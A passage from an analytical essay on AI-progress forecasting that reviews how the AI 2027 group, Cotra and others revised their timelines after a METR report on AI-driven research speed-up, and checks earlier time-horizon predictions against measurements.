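METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase. They concluded that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

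They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put even odds on reaching this point before 2029.

Several of the new forecasts are simple extrapolations. Extending employees' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028, and extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. For the main model, the group kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which give a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes the dates later, because it implies slower growth in the speed-up than in most of the simulations that reach 1.7.

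This filtering is questionable because an observation that had a probability under 4% in the model is evidence that the model is wrong somewhere. The filter keeps the model's most extreme runs, and the forecast then relies on their predictions. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The input is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3. With AI responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be 1.2 or 2.6.

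thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He notes that small differences in acceleration make dramatic differences to dates.

### How the forecasts have done

The fastest of the 2025 curves have already proved wrong. titotal calculated that, with Jurkovic's median inputs, the 80% horizon would reach six weeks, or 250 work hours, in mid-2026. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was 4 hours, about six doublings short. Most of the error came from assuming that research would speed up, since the curve would not have reached 250 hours until autumn 2027 if it had assumed only that doubling times would shorten.

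METR's original trend was too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. Doubling every seven months from there gives about one hour by April 2026, a quarter of the measured value.

The group has also graded the *AI 2027* scenario as a whole. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. By August their range was 70% to 90%, with AI's speed-up of research among the measures furthest behind. Three months later, based on METR's report, they judged that speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large reversal is probably due more to the difficulty of measuring the speed-up than to what happened in those months.

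Cotra's January median of 24 hours for METR's longest 50% horizon by the end of 2026 is easier to check, because it gives a quantity and a date. After METR measured Opus 4.6 in February, one more doubling in the almost eleven months left would have been enough to reach 24 hours. In March she guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it. She had also looked at the 19 tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once but only four reliably.

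Her new guess in effect extends the latest measurement at the fast rate, since a 12-hour horizon that doubles every three and a half months reaches 100 hours by the end of December. By November the best reported result was GPT-6 Astra's "about a work week". If that means 40 hours, her January median was 0.7 doublings too low and her March guess is so far 1.3 doublings too high. The year is not over and METR has changed its tasks, but the January forecast may prove closer.
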